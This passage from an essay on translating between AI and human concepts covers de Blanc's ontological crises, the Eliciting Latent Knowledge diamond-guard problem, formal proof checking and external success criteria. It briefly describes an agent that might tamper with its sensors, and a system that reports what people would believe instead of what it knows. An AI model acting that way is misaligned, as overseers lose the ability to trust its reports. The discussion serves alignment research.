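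The weak form is easier to test, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by how much of the system's behaviour people can explain. Suppose a system correctly predicts which of two treatments will work better 95 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. If doctors who have studied the best available explanation reach 65 per cent, the explanation recovers 15 of the 45 points by which the system beats guessing, or one third. If this fraction stayed low for many systems despite years of serious work, and fell as the systems became more capable, the weak form would look doubtful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks should then consider changing direction.

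### Goals stated in an old ontology

An AI system can face a translation problem of its own when it replaces one ontology with another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2018; first circulated in 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics. Its programmers want it to keep a region at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, so its goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

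Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the agent will have whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change its surroundings, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its sensors instead.

He proposes translating each state of the new ontology into the old one and then applying the old goal. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program found this translation:

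| New location | Old location | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The program searched for a way to translate between the two models in both directions, so that either could be used in place of the other. Suppose the agent is at new location 4 and moves right. We translate its position to old location 3, the old model predicts that it will reach old location 4, and we translate this back to new location 5, which is correct.

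The method doesn't always work so well. An agent that moves right from new location 2 should reach location 3, but the same procedure puts it at location 4 about 72 per cent of the time. Because four locations can't exactly match five, the program minimised the total error in where the agent would go and what it would see, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

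With this translation, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. In the old ontology, the right end was also the place three steps from the left end. In the new one, the right end is location 5, and the place three steps from the left end is location 4. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might be right to stop at location 4, and that would make sense if its programmers had cared about how far it walked. Neither the translation nor the agent's predictions can settle whether they cared about that distance or about reaching the end.

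De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. Later researchers took up the harder case of a system that learns an ontology nobody designed. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond, and asked how to train it to report whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on questions they can answer themselves. But a system that predicts what people would believe after watching the cameras would do as well on those questions as one that reports what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu did not find a general solution.

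Wentworth and Lorell's theorems on natural latents are little help here, because they apply only to models that make the same predictions, and people want a more capable system because it makes better predictions than they do.

### What outsiders can check

People can check a system's predictions without sharing its concepts, as long as they can recognise the outcomes. The system that studied lifespans could predict which districts will have the most deaths next year, and officials could count the deaths without knowing what the crucial factor is. They could also follow its advice in randomly chosen districts and compare these with the rest. But such tests cover only the outcomes that somebody decides to record.

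Mathematicians can check some kinds of reasoning in a similar way, by having a computer verify each step of a formal proof. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. According to the paper, two organisations that support Lean certified the next day that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. If so, mathematicians could justify accepting the theorem long before anyone could explain why the argument worked or which of its ideas mattered.

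A formal check shows that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions are the right ones. Suppose a system defines a prime as a whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself. This definition makes 1 a prime, although mathematicians exclude it. The system could then prove that there is a prime smaller than 2, and the proof would pass the check. Someone who read the definition could notice that it differs from the standard one, which is why it matters that people can read a theorem's statement and definitions even if they can't follow its proof.

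Deciding which definition of "prime" is better takes a different kind of judgement. Excluding 1 means that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. If 1 were prime, 6 would be 2 × 3, but also 1 × 2 × 3, and so on. This is a good reason to exclude 1, but a proof checker can't assess it.

Hadari and Koberda regard choosing definitions as a substantial part of mathematics. They note that the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 visibly added many results but far fewer new concepts and questions. To learn how much mathematical concepts could differ, they propose creating many isolated communities of AI systems, each developing its own mathematics.

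Anyone comparing these communities would have to translate between them, and would judge the translations by their own concepts. Hadari and Koberda conclude that there may be no neutral standpoint for the comparison. If the communities' goals can't be translated either, researchers need an external criterion of success. For example, they could ask every community the same questions about finite graphs (networks of points and lines) and check the answers independently.

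Researchers could use such a criterion to rank concepts they don't understand. They could give a new concept to one community, withhold it from an otherwise similar one, and compare how many questions each community answers and how much computing it needs. Hadari and Koberda suggest comparisons of roughly this kind but have not carried them out. Such a comparison would rank concepts for one purpose, as the scores for colour words do.

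An external criterion also measures only what people include in it. If the hospital's managers judged systems by how well they predicted deaths, they would rank the system that ignores consent highest. To account for consent, they would have to add it to the criterion themselves and ask the patients about it.
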